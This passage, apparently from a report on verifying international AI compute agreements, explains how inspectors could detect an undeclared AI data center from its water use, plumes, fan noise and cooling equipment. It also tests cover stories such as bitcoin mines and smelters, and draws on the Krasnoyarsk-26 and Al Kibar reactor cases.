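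Plumes are therefore easiest to see in cold, damp weather, when a tower evaporates less water for the same heat. They tend to vanish on hot, dry days, when it evaporates the most. A plume is good evidence that a tower is working, and Epoch AI used vapour this way at Horinger. But the length of a plume is a poor measure of how much heat the tower is removing. A site that evaporates water only above 29°C will rarely produce a plume.

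### Intakes, outfalls and permits

Most data centers don't draw water from rivers or discharge into them. Nearly all large American ones buy water from a public utility, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, and Meta sends all its discharge to third parties such as municipal sewers. Pipes between a supposed warehouse and a river are still worth a closer look.

An intake usually has a screen to keep out fish and debris, with a pump house on or near the bank. The outfall may be an open channel or a pipe below the surface, and in winter it can keep a patch of water free of ice. Satellites can photograph the structures on the bank but not a pipe on the riverbed.

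In the United States, an operator who discharges directly into a river needs a permit under the Clean Water Act. Permits for warm water commonly limit its flow or temperature, and operators have to report measurements to the regulator. An inspector can calculate the heat from the flow and the temperature rise. The reported measurements are better evidence than the permit limits, which only give the most that the operator may discharge. An operator hiding a site may have no permit, or may describe the water as coming from another process.

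Blowdown, the water drained from cooling towers, carries very little heat. A 100 MW site whose towers run at four cycles of concentration drains about 14 litres a second. If that water is 10 K warmer than the supply, it carries away less than 0.6 MW, because nearly all the heat has left in the vapour. An ordinary sewer temperature therefore doesn't indicate how much heat the towers shed.

An inspector checking a river needs thermometers both upstream and downstream of the outfall, because the water may warm by several degrees between morning and afternoon. Once mixed in, 100 MW of heat warms a river carrying 50 cubic metres a second by about 0.5°C, which ordinary temperature loggers can detect. The rise is only about 0.05°C in a river ten times as large, so the downstream thermometer would have to be close to the outfall. A sewage works or tributary between the two thermometers could cause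 a similar difference.

### What fan noise reveals

WBHM's *Data centers are booming. But there are big energy and environmental risks* reports that noise is a common complaint about data centers. Neighbours may therefore notice a site before an inspector does. How far the sound carries depends on the equipment, the ground, the wind and any walls in between.

A calculation gives the scale. Suppose a site sheds 100 MW through 67 air-cooled chillers, each of which removes 1.5 MW and has a sound power of 100 decibels, a typical value for a large machine. Sound power describes what a machine emits, not what a listener hears. Decibels are logarithmic, so 67 such machines emit 118 decibels together. If the sound spreads evenly over open ground, then

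level at the listener = 118 − 20 × log₁₀(distance in metres) − 8

This gives 56 decibels at 500 metres, about the level of a normal conversation, then 50 at 1 kilometre and 44 at 2 kilometres. The air absorbs a few more decibels per kilometre. On a still night in the countryside, where the background may be 30 decibels, people could hear the site from more than 2 kilometres away. Beside a busy road they might not notice it at 500 metres. A 10 MW site with the same machines would be 10 decibels quieter at each distance.

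Loudness is a poor guide to how hard the computers are working, because operators slow the fans when the outside air is cold, and halving a fan's speed makes it roughly 15 decibels quieter. A full data center on a winter night can therefore be quieter than the same building half empty on a hot afternoon.

The pitch of the sound is more useful, because it can reveal the speed of the fans, which a satellite image does not show. A fan with five blades that turns 15 times a second produces a tone at 75 hertz, and the tone drops as the fan slows. If the inspector also knows the size and number of the fans and the temperature of the exhaust air, they can use the speed to roughly estimate the heat. In practice, dozens of fans running at slightly different speeds produce a blurred hum rather than a clear tone.

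A given model of chiller sounds the same whether it cools AI chips, ordinary servers or frozen food, so a recording made at the fence cannot show what is producing the heat.

### Who can observe each sign

The table lists who can observe each sign and whether they need the host country's help. Declared data centers without AI chips can produce all of these signs.

| Sign | Who can observe it | Is the host country's cooperation needed? | Innocent uses that share it |
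|---|---|---|---|
| High water use with a summer peak | Water utility; inspector with its records | Yes, unless the utility publishes the figures | Irrigation, cold stores, large air-conditioned buildings |
| Little water returned to the sewer | Water and sewer utilities; inspector with meter readings | Yes | Drinks factories, plant nurseries, any site with cooling towers |
| Vapour plume | Satellite operator, neighbour, inspector | Not for satellite images | Power stations, factories, large air-conditioning systems |
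| Intake or outfall | Satellite operator if it is on the bank; neighbour, inspector | Not for structures visible from above; yes for a search under water | Power stations, waterworks, fish farms, paper mills |
| Discharge permit and measurements | Regulator; inspector with its records | Yes, unless the records are public | Power stations, sewage works, factories |
| Warmer water downstream | Inspector or neighbour with thermometers; satellite operator if the warm area is large | Usually, for access to the river | Power stations, sewage works, tributaries |
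| Fan noise | Neighbour, inspector | Yes for measurements at the fence; neighbours' complaints may be public | Cold stores, hospitals, factories |

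## Testing the claim that a site is a bitcoin mine, a smelter or an ordinary data center

The operator of an undeclared site could admit that it produces a lot of heat but give an innocent reason. Bitcoin mines, smelters and ordinary data centers all use a lot of electricity, so a large substation and a high power bill would not look odd at any of them. But they need different cooling, so an inspector can compare the equipment on the site with what the claimed use would require. This comparison works well when the operator falsely claims to run a smelter, less well when the claim is a bitcoin mine, and poorly when it is an ordinary data center.

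### How bitcoin mines shed heat

A bitcoin mine is a building, or a yard of containers, full of computers that guess numbers to solve a mathematical puzzle. A correct guess earns new bitcoin. The computers, called miners, use chips designed only for this calculation, so they cannot train AI models.

A typical air-cooled miner is a metal box the size of a large shoebox, with fans at the ends. It draws 3 to 4 kW, and manufacturers commonly allow intake air of up to 40 or 45°C, so the operator only has to draw outside air in through one side of a building and blow it out the other. Million Miner's *Bitmain Antspace HK3 (DWT-C) Hydro Mining Container*, a dealer's product page, mentions a container where more than 180 air-cooled miners draw 658 kW and forced ventilation removes the heat. If the air warms by 20°C, the container needs about 27 cubic metres of air a second. From above, such a mine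 looks like a group of long sheds or containers with louvres and fans in the sides and no separate coolers.

Other operators use immersion cooling, in which the mining machines sit in tanks of oil that does not conduct electricity. Pumps circulate the oil through a heat exchanger, and a water loop carries the heat to dry coolers or cooling towers outdoors. The method works with oil at 40 to 50°C.

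In a water-cooled miner, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, much as in a liquid-cooled AI server. *Specifications and other information of ANTMINER S21XP Hyd*, from the leading Chinese manufacturer Bitmain, lists one such machine as drawing 5,676 watts and accepting water at 20 to 50°C. At the listed flow of 8 to 10 litres a minute, the water warms by 8 to 10°C.

Colder water would bring little benefit to a bitcoin miner like this one. The performance curves in Bitmain's *S21 XP Hyd. Product Manual* (2024) show that the miner runs at the same speed with water anywhere from 20 to 50°C. It uses the same amount of electricity per guess up to 35°C and about 12% more at 50°C. The matching dry cooler supplies water 5°C warmer than the outside air, so the miner can keep working when it is 45°C outside.

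Dealers sell these machines in standard containers. Mining Store's *Bitmain ANTSPACE HK3 V7 Dry Tower Guide* describes one that holds 210 miners and draws 1,200 kW. Each of its dry coolers sheds 650 kW, so the container needs two. Coin Mining Central's *ANTBOX HK3 (With DWT-T) Antminer Hydro Container* lists a hybrid tower, partly dry and partly evaporative, that sheds 1,000 kW and is 5.8 metres long and 2.2 metres wide. Million Miner sells a version whose tower can sit on top of the container.

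A water-cooled mine that draws 100 MW would have about 80 containers and about 150 dry coolers or 100 hybrid towers. Bitmain's *ANTSPACE HK3 Liquid Cooling System Operation and Maintenance* also allows the coolant to pass its heat to an outside cold source through a plate heat exchanger, so a mine could have one central cooling plant instead of a tower for each container. It would then look more like a conventional data center.

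### Why mines rarely have chillers or backup generators

Electricity is a mine's main running cost. A 100 MW site that runs typical chillers all year uses about 20 MW for refrigeration, which costs almost $9 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to Bitmain's curves, the operator would gain almost no extra computing from it. On the few days too hot for dry coolers, it is cheaper to slow the machines down or switch them off.

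Backup generators make little sense for a mine for a similar reason. Each guess is independent of the previous one, so a mine that loses power loses income during the outage but no earlier work. Diesel power costs several times as much as the cheap grid power that mines look for, and usually more than the value of the bitcoin it would earn.

Some mines save money by accepting power interruptions. Core Scientific, which had ten American sites at the end of 2025, says in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* that it has contracts for interruptible power and tries to take advantage of them.

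A power cut does more damage to AI training than to bitcoin mining. Thousands of chips work on one calculation, and if they stop, the operator loses all the work done since the last saved copy. Commercial customers also pay for chips to be available nearly all the time. An AI company therefore has reasons to buy backup power, and it may need chillers too.

Large numbers of chillers and generators are therefore evidence against the claim that a site is a mine. Their absence is much weaker evidence for the claim, because some AI sites also have few chillers and little backup power. Some mines may also have many chillers or generators. SatVu mentions rooftop chillers at the mine in Rockdale, although it may mean dry coolers.

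### Two mines that now hold AI chips

Many mining companies have openly switched to AI since 2024, mainly because they already have large grid connections. *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, 2026) profiles a manager at Bitfarms, which is becoming Keel Infrastructure, who concluded in late 2023 that the company's electricity supply was worth more than its mining machines. Core Scientific intends to convert all its sites within three years. These conversions are useful natural experiments because the location and often the building stay the same while the computers change.

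The best-documented case is Helios in Afton, Texas, which opened in 2022 as a 180 MW bitcoin mine designed for immersion cooling. The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the site's new owner, Galaxy, finished the first phase of the conversion in July 2026 and delivered 133 MW of IT capacity to the cloud company CoreWeave.

*Reinventing Helios for the Next Generation of AI Infrastructure*, by the builder, Clayco, describes the conversion. Clayco kept the old building's 320-metre-long shell and raised it by about 70 centimetres to fit new equipment. It then installed 95 prefabricated chiller units, 10 pipe racks and more than 120 electrical modules. The site has 1.4 MW of IT power per chiller, close to the heat load that one large air-cooled chiller can remove. The work took about 18 months, from removing the mining equipment to the final tests.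 About 1,350 people worked on the site at its peak, and it needed temporary housing and its own concrete plant.

Much of this was visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios*, a database entry with a series of dated images, reports cleared land on 31 May 2025. By 27 August, steel frames for the chillers and concrete pads for backup generators were visible. By April 2026, rows of equipment stood along both sides of the building. Comparing these images with one of the old mine would have shown that the site was no longer being prepared for mining. Epoch AI estimates that the first building can hold 160,000 H100-equivalents.

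It was harder to tell when the chips started working. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026) notes that the old mine already had buildings and a grid connection, so there were fewer changes for satellites to detect. The hall looked finished for weeks, and little changed in May and June. On 31 July, a drone's thermal camera showed warm cooling equipment and hot fan decks, while a project database still gave 30 November as the start date.

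Helios is an easy case because nobody was hiding it and its owner chose a design with many chillers. IREN's 50 MW site in Prince George, British Columbia, is harder for an inspector to judge. Blockspace's *IREN doubles GPU fleet and raises ARR target to $500 million* (2025) reports that IREN was installing AI chips there and moving surplus mining machines to its other sites. IREN's *Prince George* lists more than 23,000 AI chips installed or on order and describes the site as air-cooled, with an average PUE of 1.1.

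Blockspace's list of the chips in IREN's fleet allows a rough check. Most are NVIDIA B200s or B300s, which can run in air-cooled servers. About 1,200 are GB300s, which need liquid cooling. At about 1.8 kW per chip for the newer servers, plus network equipment, the whole fleet would draw roughly 46 MW, which is about all the power Prince George can supply. By the 8-bit measure, the fleet equals around 50,000 H100s.

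The low PUE suggests that this site does not depend on chillers, which is plausible given the cool climate. Typical chillers would add 0.25 to the PUE if they ran all year. An average PUE of 1.1 would allow their full use for only about 40% of the year, even if nothing else on the site used overhead power. So a sizable AI site can keep the air cooling of a mine, and an inspector who waited for chillers to appear might never see any.

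The racks there may not be especially sparse either. IREN's *Mackenzie Data Center* describes another air-cooled site in British Columbia, with 80 MW and racks of up to 70 kW. To cool such a rack with air that warms by 15°C, fans have to push almost 4 cubic metres a second through it. That is a strong wind at the front of the rack, but much weaker than the near-gale a 227 kW rack would need.

### Where a water-cooled mine and an AI hall look alike

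An inspector outside cannot tell a water-cooled mine from an AI hall by their dry coolers if both shed the same amount of heat through them. Bitmain's miner can take in water at 45°C and return it at 53 to 55°C, almost the same temperatures as in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks. With the same liquid temperatures and weather, the operators need the same airflow and could buy the same coolers, whose fans would sound alike and look equally warm in a thermal image.

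Cooling towers don't distinguish AI data centers from bitcoin mines either. Supermicro's *Liquid Cooling Solutions* lists towers that each remove up to 10 MW of heat from liquid-cooled servers and accept water above 60°C, and some mines use hybrid towers that also evaporate water.

A water-cooled mine can also have a power density similar to an AI data center's. The Bitmain miner packs 5.7 kW into about 12 litres, or about 470 kW per cubic metre. An NVIDIA rack with 72 Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kW in a little over one cubic metre, based on dimensions from Epoch AI. A small building with an enormous cooling plant could therefore be a real water-cooled mine.

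The most useful remaining difference is the smaller, colder cooling loop that most AI halls need for air-cooled equipment. If air has to remove 20% of the heat from 83 MW of IT equipment, that loop carries about 17 MW, which requires about 11 large chillers. A mine may have air conditioning for its electrical rooms, but its load is much smaller. In the newest racks, liquid cools nearly everything, so the cold loop is smaller and the difference is harder to see. If an AI hall with these racks also has no generators, distinguishing it from a mine could require an inspection inside.

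### Why a false smelter is easier to expose

An aluminium smelter runs a direct current through large cells, called pots, in which molten salt at about 960°C dissolves aluminium oxide (alumina). The current separates the metal from the oxygen. Smelters typically use about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminium. A little less than half of that energy goes into producing the metal, and the rest becomes heat.

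A smelter that draws 100 MW sheds around 55 MW as heat and makes about 170 tonnes of aluminium a day. At 300,000 amperes it would have about 80 pots, housed in buildings called potrooms with a combined length of several hundred metres. A smelter this size is small, since modern ones often use 500 MW or more.

Most of the heat leaves the potroom without any coolers. Air enters near the floor, warms around the pots and rises through vents along the ridge of the roof. Ducts carry the fumes from the pots to a gas-treatment plant with filters and a stack. Some equipment needs water cooling, such as the casting machines and the rectifiers that produce the direct current. Casting 170 tonnes a day releases only about 2 MW, so a few small cooling towers would be enough.

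An AI site of the same power would need cooling equipment for 100 MW, perhaps 20 times as much as the smelter needs. A smelter would not ordinarily need rows of dry coolers or chillers on that scale. A thermal image taken at night could add to the evidence, because hot air at a working smelter should warm the vents along the whole length of the potroom roof, while an AI site releases its heat at the coolers. The liquid that heats those coolers is at 30 to 60°C, so it cannot warm them above 60°C, and the roof of the hall may be barely warmer than the air.

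The missing materials would be just as revealing. To make 170 tonnes of aluminium a day, the smelter needs about 330 tonnes of alumina, or a dozen lorry loads, along with carbon blocks for the pots. An operator faking a smelter could build a long shed with roof vents, but would also need deliveries, silos and finished metal. If a real smelter conceals a data center, however, the deliveries and hot vents are genuine, so the inspector has to look for extra heat.

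### Steelworks and chlorine plants

A steelworks that melts scrap with electricity is a better cover for cooling towers, because water cools the walls and roof of the furnace. But its molten steel, at about 1,600°C, is far hotter than anything in a data center. It radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres, compared with about 9 for the casing of a cooling unit at 50°C. At 1.6 micrometres, a band that satellites use to find gas flares and furnaces at night, a square metre of molten steel emits about ten billion times as much as a square metre of the casing. At 10 micrometres it emits only about 75 times as much. Sensors tuned to very hot sources can therefore detect an exposed furnace or burning gas, but not a data center. If a claimed steelworks never shows a hot source on clear nights, the inspector should doubt the claim, though a furnace under a closed roof may be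 visible only occasionally. The inspector can also check for scrap, which is hard to fake in the quantities required. A steelworks with an average load of 100 MW would melt some 6,000 tonnes a day, at about 0.4 megawatt-hours per tonne.

Chlorine production is closer to a data center in temperature. Plants make chlorine by passing a current through salt water, usually in cells at 80 to 90°C, and remove part of the heat with heat exchangers and cooling towers. A hot-source sensor would detect neither the chlorine plant nor the data center. But only about a quarter to a third of a chlorine plant's electricity becomes heat, and the rest goes into the products. A 100 MW plant with cooling equipment for 100 MW would therefore have about three times as much as it needs. A chlorine plant would also need salt deliveries, tanks for chlorine and caustic soda, and some way to use or release hydrogen.

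### The limits of telling AI from an ordinary data center

An ordinary data center runs services such as websites, email and company databases. It sheds heat with the same kinds of chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers as an AI site, and it nearly always has backup generators. The outdoor signs Epoch AI looks for therefore do not distinguish an AI site from a large cloud site.

The clearest difference is inside the building, where an inspector could see it at once from the number of racks and the thick coolant pipes. Core Scientific puts conventional racks at about 5 to 15 kW and says that AI increasingly requires 50 kW or more, with many new racks above 100 kW. A site with 83 MW of IT power would need 8,300 racks at 10 kW each but only 830 at 100 kW.

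The heat from all the racks reaches the outdoor coolers through the same pipes. An observer can estimate the total from the cooling equipment, but can tell little about how many racks produced it or whether the chips were training a model or storing photographs. An ordinary data center could even have more chillers than an AI site, because its air-cooled servers may need colder water than the newest AI racks do.

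The size of the building can provide evidence against ordinary cloud computing. If each rack takes up about 3 square metres, including the space around it, then 8,300 ordinary racks need about 25,000 square metres of floor. A building with only 5,000 square metres could hold about 1,700 racks, which would have to average about 50 kW each to use 83 MW. That would be strong evidence against ordinary cloud computing, although a water-cooled mine could still explain it. A larger building would not rule out AI, because an operator can spread AI racks out or use less dense, air-cooled ones.

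Scher and Thiergart conclude that satellite information is unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They note that the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside. But some powerful chips, including versions of the H100, work with air cooling. They also expect that a well-resourced state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling equipment.

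Scher and Thiergart wrote this in November 2024, before racks above 100 kW became common in new AI halls. If an operator uses such racks and doesn't disguise them, images may now be more informative than they expected. At Horinger in China, Cottier and Bye could pick out the probable AI buildings because one owner had cooled similar buildings so differently. But some AI servers are still air-cooled, as at Prince George, and a state with a stock of older chips would not need the densest racks. Scher and Thiergart's conclusion still holds for a single site whose operator wants it to look ordinary.

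Sites that claim to be ordinary data centers are also often telling the truth. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that there are about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and that more than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 went to uses other than AI. AI's share has grown since then, but an inspector who suspected every large cloud site would still mostly find ordinary servers.

Inspectors inside the site could calculate how much power the declared servers should use and compare it with a meter reading. Scher and Thiergart suggest this as a way to detect undeclared chips, but warn that it becomes difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and other computing, as most large cloud sites do.

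The table compares the cover stories. It assumes that the claimed plant is not really there.

| Claimed use | Cooling it normally needs | What would count against the claim | When an AI site could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled bitcoin mine | Outside air blown through sheds or containers | Many chillers; rows of backup generators | Air-cooled AI servers in a cool climate |
| Water-cooled or immersion-cooled mine | Dry coolers or hybrid towers, with liquid often at 35 to 50°C | More than a few chillers; rows of backup generators | Liquid-cooled AI racks with dry coolers and little or no backup power |
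| Aluminium smelter | Air rising through roof vents; a few MW of water cooling | Coolers for tens of MW; cool roof vents; no alumina deliveries | Rarely, if the coolers are in view |
| Electric steelworks | Cooling towers and hot-gas ducts | No very hot source on many clear nights; little scrap or steel | If the inspector sees only the cooling towers |
| Chlorine plant | Heat exchangers and towers for about a quarter to a third of the power used | Cooling for nearly all the power; no salt deliveries or chemical tanks | If the inspector sees only the cooling towers |
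| Ordinary data center | Chillers, dry coolers or towers, with backup generators | Much more heat than ordinary racks could produce on that floor area | In most cases |

### A declared 100 MW mine with chillers and generators

Suppose an operator declares a water-cooled bitcoin mine that draws 100 MW. Satellite images show one long hall with 70 air-cooled chillers beside it and 36 large generators in rows. At about 1.5 MW each, the chillers could remove 105 MW of heat, enough for the whole site. The generators, at a typical 3 MW each, could supply all its power.

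The declared mine should have about 150 dry coolers and should not need the cooling plant or backup supply that the operator has bought. The cooling plant could use a fifth of the site's electricity, and the backup supply would cost more to run than the mine could earn while running on it. Both purchases are what one would expect of a commercial AI site or an ordinary data center. They are odd for a bitcoin mine, but several innocent explanations remain.

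The site may be a mine that is being converted to another use. Core Scientific reports waits of 12 to 18 months or longer for generators and advanced cooling equipment, and says it keeps mining at sites under conversion to meet its existing power commitments. New chillers can therefore stand beside working mining machines for a while. The official description may also lag behind the owner's plans. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, July 2026) reported that the owner of a mine on Seneca Lake in New York wanted to turn it into a data center and sought another 200 MW from the grid to do so. The state's environmental department had not yet received an application for the change.

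This explanation becomes less convincing with time. The first phase at Helios took about 18 months. If the chillers have been in place for two years and appear warm night after night, they have probably been cooling a large load, and the operator should be able to say what it is. If the new load is AI chips, an agreement may already require the operator to report them.

Part of the hall could hold ordinary servers for customers, who would expect cooling and backup power. In that case the declaration is incomplete, but there may be no AI chips. Or the mining company may have taken over an older data center or factory along with its equipment. Archived images would show whether the chillers were there before the company took over, and thermal images could show whether they are idle.

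The generators may have a separate purpose. The mine on Seneca Lake sits at a power plant, and a mine on a weak grid might make its own electricity or sell some. Either use would explain the generators but not the chillers. Generators used this way would run for long periods and produce hot exhaust, while backup units run only for tests and power cuts.

Inspectors could also check whether the site's load falls when electricity is expensive, as a mine's often does, and whether bitcoin network records are consistent with the 8 billion billion guesses a second that a mine of this size should make. That figure assumes about 17,000 of Bitmain's water-cooled miners, so inspectors who enter the hall should find about that many.

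## Looking for heat sent into rock, rivers or the sea

The checks so far work best when an inspector can find the coolers, or at least the pipes and meters. An operator could avoid having rows of fans outside by putting the computers inside a mountain or on the seabed, or by piping the heat into a river. Rock absorbs far too little heat to cool a 100 MW data center. A large river or the open sea can absorb that much heat while barely warming, so the inspector has to look mainly for pipes, pumps and cables, and for the work of installing them.

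### How little heat rock absorbs

Rock can hold a lot of heat, but heat travels through it slowly. If air or water keeps a tunnel wall at a fixed temperature and the rock behind it is thick, each square metre of wall absorbs

q = k × ΔT / √(π × α × t)

Here q is in watts per square metre, and ΔT is how much warmer the wall is than the undisturbed rock. The conductivity k is about 3 watts per metre per degree for granite. The diffusivity α, which measures how fast a change in temperature spreads, is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ square metres a second, and t is the time in seconds. For a wall that stays 30 K warmer than the rock, the figure after a year is

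q = 3 × 30 / √(3.14 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 8 watts per square metre

A 100 MW site would need over 12 square kilometres of rock wall to absorb its heat. The wall absorbs less as the nearby rock warms, falling from about 28 watts per square metre after a month to 4 after four years. If the operator let the walls warm gradually, so that they were 30 K warmer only at the end of the first year, the site would still need about 8 square kilometres.

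The formula is for a flat wall. The rock around a round tunnel 10 metres wide absorbs more heat, about 15 watts per square metre after a year, because the heat spreads outwards into more and more rock. But 100 MW would still take roughly 200 kilometres of tunnel, and the tunnels would have to be far enough apart not to warm the same rock. A 1 MW site would need about 2 kilometres, so a very small site in an old mine might be able to send its heat into the rock for a while.

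An inspector can't expect to see the warm rock from above. Heat takes a couple of years to spread through 10 metres of rock and more than two centuries to spread through 100 metres, so the hillside over a deep tunnel stays at its normal temperature. The places to check are the openings where air or water carries the heat out.

### Where underground data centers send their heat

In western Norway, Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine beside a fjord, and Green Mountain's site near Stavanger occupies a former NATO ammunition store. Both are cooled with cold fjord water, which takes up heat from a separate freshwater loop through heat exchangers and then flows back to the fjord.

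Satellite images can show the tunnel entrances, roads and power supply of such a site, but not the submerged pipe. To remove 100 MW of heat by warming seawater 10 K, an operator needs about 2.5 cubic metres of water a second. At 2 metres a second, that flow fits through one pipe about 1.3 metres wide, so an inspector on the shore would be looking for something the size of a large storm drain.

Tencent's data center in Guizhou, in southern China, lies in tunnels under a hill and relies largely on outside air for cooling. Heat exchangers, helped by evaporation, pass the servers' heat to the air. Air cooling needs much larger openings than water cooling. A 100 MW site needs about 4,150 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 20 K. At 10 metres a second, a strong wind, the exhaust openings would total about 415 square metres, or five or six shafts each 10 metres across. The intakes would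 need a similar area.

Exhaust shafts that size would be detectable. If their linings were 20 K warmer than the ground and all lay within one Landsat pixel, they would raise that pixel's apparent temperature by about 0.8 K. In a HotSat image they would cover about 34 pixels. Snow would melt around them, and their fans would be audible. An inspector would also want an oblique view of the hillside to check for a horizontal tunnel mouth. Working mines and road tunnels also have ventilation shafts, but a large, steady flow of warm air from a mine that produces little ore would look odd.

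None of these three data centers is secret, so they show where the heat goes but not how well a state could hide it. Generating power underground would still require openings, because generators take in air and give off hot exhaust.

A site could also send its heat into groundwater. The Times of Israel's *Suspicious site near Lebanon border 'warrants inspection'* describes a report on a suspected underground nuclear site in Syria, close to an aquifer. According to the report, groundwater could cool a reactor there without cooling facilities above ground, although this would be unusual. Satellite images showed large amounts of excavated limestone, attempts to conceal the digging and, in 2012, a mobile drill rig, but this evidence did not prove that the site held a reactor.

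Cooling with groundwater is hard to scale up because it takes so much water. Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 K takes 2.4 cubic metres a second, enough to supply a city of about a million people. A productive well might yield 60 litres a second, so the operator would need about 40 of them, and somewhere to discharge the warm water. An inspector could look for wellheads and drill rigs, or for falling water levels in neighbouring wells.

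### The underground reactors on the Yenisei

The Soviet Union built a plutonium plant 250 to 300 metres underground at Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed town on the Yenisei River in Siberia. According to Zhang and von Hippel, its three reactors started up in 1958, 1961 and 1964 and had a combined thermal power of up to 6,000 MW, as much heat as 60 data centers of 100 MW each. The first two passed river water through once for cooling and returned it to the river. The third, which also supplied heat and electricity to the town, used river water in a secondary loop.

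Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the Yenisei might have hidden this heat from the ASTER satellite sensor if the water mixed perfectly. A reactor that warms 16 cubic metres of water a second by 15°C sheds 1,000 MW of heat. Diluting that warming to 0.2°C, the sensor's limit, takes about 1,200 cubic metres a second. They put the Yenisei's flow at thousands of cubic metres a second or more.

By their own arithmetic, this would have worked only when the river was high. Diluting 6,000 MW to 0.2°C takes a flow of about 7,200 cubic metres a second, and at 3,000 cubic metres a second the whole river would have been nearly 0.5°C warmer. A data center's heat would be much easier to hide. Diluting 100 MW to 0.2°C takes only 120 cubic metres a second, and many rivers carry more than that. The same heat would warm the Yenisei by less than a hundredth of a degree at 3,000 cubic metres a second.

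Assuming perfect mixing understates the warming near an outfall, where the water is warmer than the river average until turbulence mixes it in. Zhang and von Hippel expected thermal satellites to detect the warm area around any discharge into surface water. They considered deliberate dispersal through deep water a theoretical exception. But the warm area from a discharge of 2.4 cubic metres a second might be much smaller than a Landsat pixel, so a boat with a thermometer would be a better tool than a satellite.

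American intelligence learned about Krasnoyarsk-26 in other ways. The National Security Archive has published a CIA report from a source who had worked at the plant's construction site. Satellite photographs added much more. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), a declassified report that uses another name for the site, lists what served an "underground area" there. Steam pipes ran from heating plants to horizontal tunnel entrances, some of them for railways. Power came from a main substation, which the analysts thought was probably under construction in 1956, and over two 35-kilovolt lines from another substation.

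The released text does not mention warm water. This is weak evidence that nobody had detected any, because the report covers the residential and industrial area rather than the reactors, and censors removed many details. The report does show that analysts could recognise a large underground site from its tunnels, steam pipes and power supply. They also found a cooling tower in a walled industrial area nearby but could not work out what that area produced.

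The reactors left radioactive traces, which a data center would not. JPRS (1992), a US government translation service, relayed a Russian news report that two of them had discharged radioactive cooling water into the Yenisei for 30 years. *Radionuclide transport in the Yenisei River* (Vakulovskii, Tertyshnik and Kabanov, 2008) presents measurements of caesium-137, cobalt-60 and other radioactive substances in the riverbed. Such substances can reveal a reactor's past operation long after the water has cooled. Clean water from a data center's heat exchanger adds only heat, which disappears soon after the computers stop.

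### Syria's hidden cooling pipes

Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, is the best-documented attempt to conceal the cooling of a large secret facility. Syria began building a plutonium-production reactor there, near the Euphrates River, in about 2001 with North Korean help. Nuclear Engineering International gives its capacity as 25 MW of heat, which analysts inferred from the reactor's dimensions and the capacity of its water-cooling system. That is within the size range of AI sites that an agreement might be designed to detect.

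Syria disguised the building with thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008) reports on a study by David Albright and Paul Brannan, who found that Syrian engineers had gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide the cooling, ventilation and power lines. The building looked small and shallow from above but stood over underground chambers tens of metres deep, which held the reactor and a reserve water tank.

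The reactor at Yongbyon has a cooling tower and a tall stack, but the one at Al Kibar had neither. According to *Syria's Short Stack* (2008), a post on the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk, their absence was puzzling until Albright and Brannan's study appeared. A reactor beside a large river does not need a cooling tower, because the river can take the heat.

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) explains how American officials identified the site. In 2005 they received indications of a joint Syrian and North Korean project somewhere in the region. Analysts then searched satellite images and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, and they saw no massive power supply or ventilation and, most importantly, no cooling system.

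The decisive evidence arrived in spring 2007 and included dozens of photographs from inside and outside the building. Some showed the reactor vessel under construction. Analysts confirmed that the photographs showed the same building as the overhead images by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, says a foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor (Hayden (2008), in *Director's Remarks at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council*).

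The cooling system became visible at about the same time. Pipes ran up a canyon from the Euphrates to an underground storage tank. Pumps would have sent water from the tank through the heat exchangers, and a separate pipeline would have returned the hot water to the river. In early August 2007, about a month before Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September, the pipeline and pump house looked complete from outside. The officials concluded that the reactor could start at any time, although it probably still needed weeks or months of testing.

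Hayden argues that the pipes would have left little doubt even without the partner's report. He was describing his own agency's success in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because his analysts already suspected the building and knew about the North Korean contacts. They also tested other explanations, such as a power station or a water-treatment plant, and each conflicted with the evidence. Without that background, pipes from a river would have been much less conclusive.

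Water pipes can also suggest an innocent use. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) says that a pipeline clearly visible in 2007 connected the building to a nearby water-treatment plant and supplied the building with water. The American briefing says that Syria began preparing a connection to a treatment plant only after the bombing, probably as a cover. To decide between two such accounts, an inspector needs dated images from before and after the event, because the order of construction can show which one is right.

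Inspectors took almost two decades to confirm this on the ground. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. After Bashar al-Assad's fall, the new government let inspectors visit during excavations. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) reports that on 29 August 2026 they saw the uncovered cooling infrastructure and found it consistent with a nuclear reactor. The agency also confirmed its earlier assessment of the reactor type, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board then closed its investigation.

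The reactor at Al Kibar never ran, so the case provides no evidence on whether an inspector could detect warm water. Its 25 MW would have warmed a river carrying 500 cubic metres a second by about 0.01°C once mixed in. Syria hid the cooling well enough to confuse analysts who had only pictures of the finished building, but it still had to lay pipes to the river, and it laid them where satellites could see them a few months before the reactor could start.

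### Why a lake hides heat badly

A river keeps bringing cold water, but a lake with little flow through it has to lose the heat through its surface. Once its temperature has settled,

heat = K × area × average rise in surface temperature

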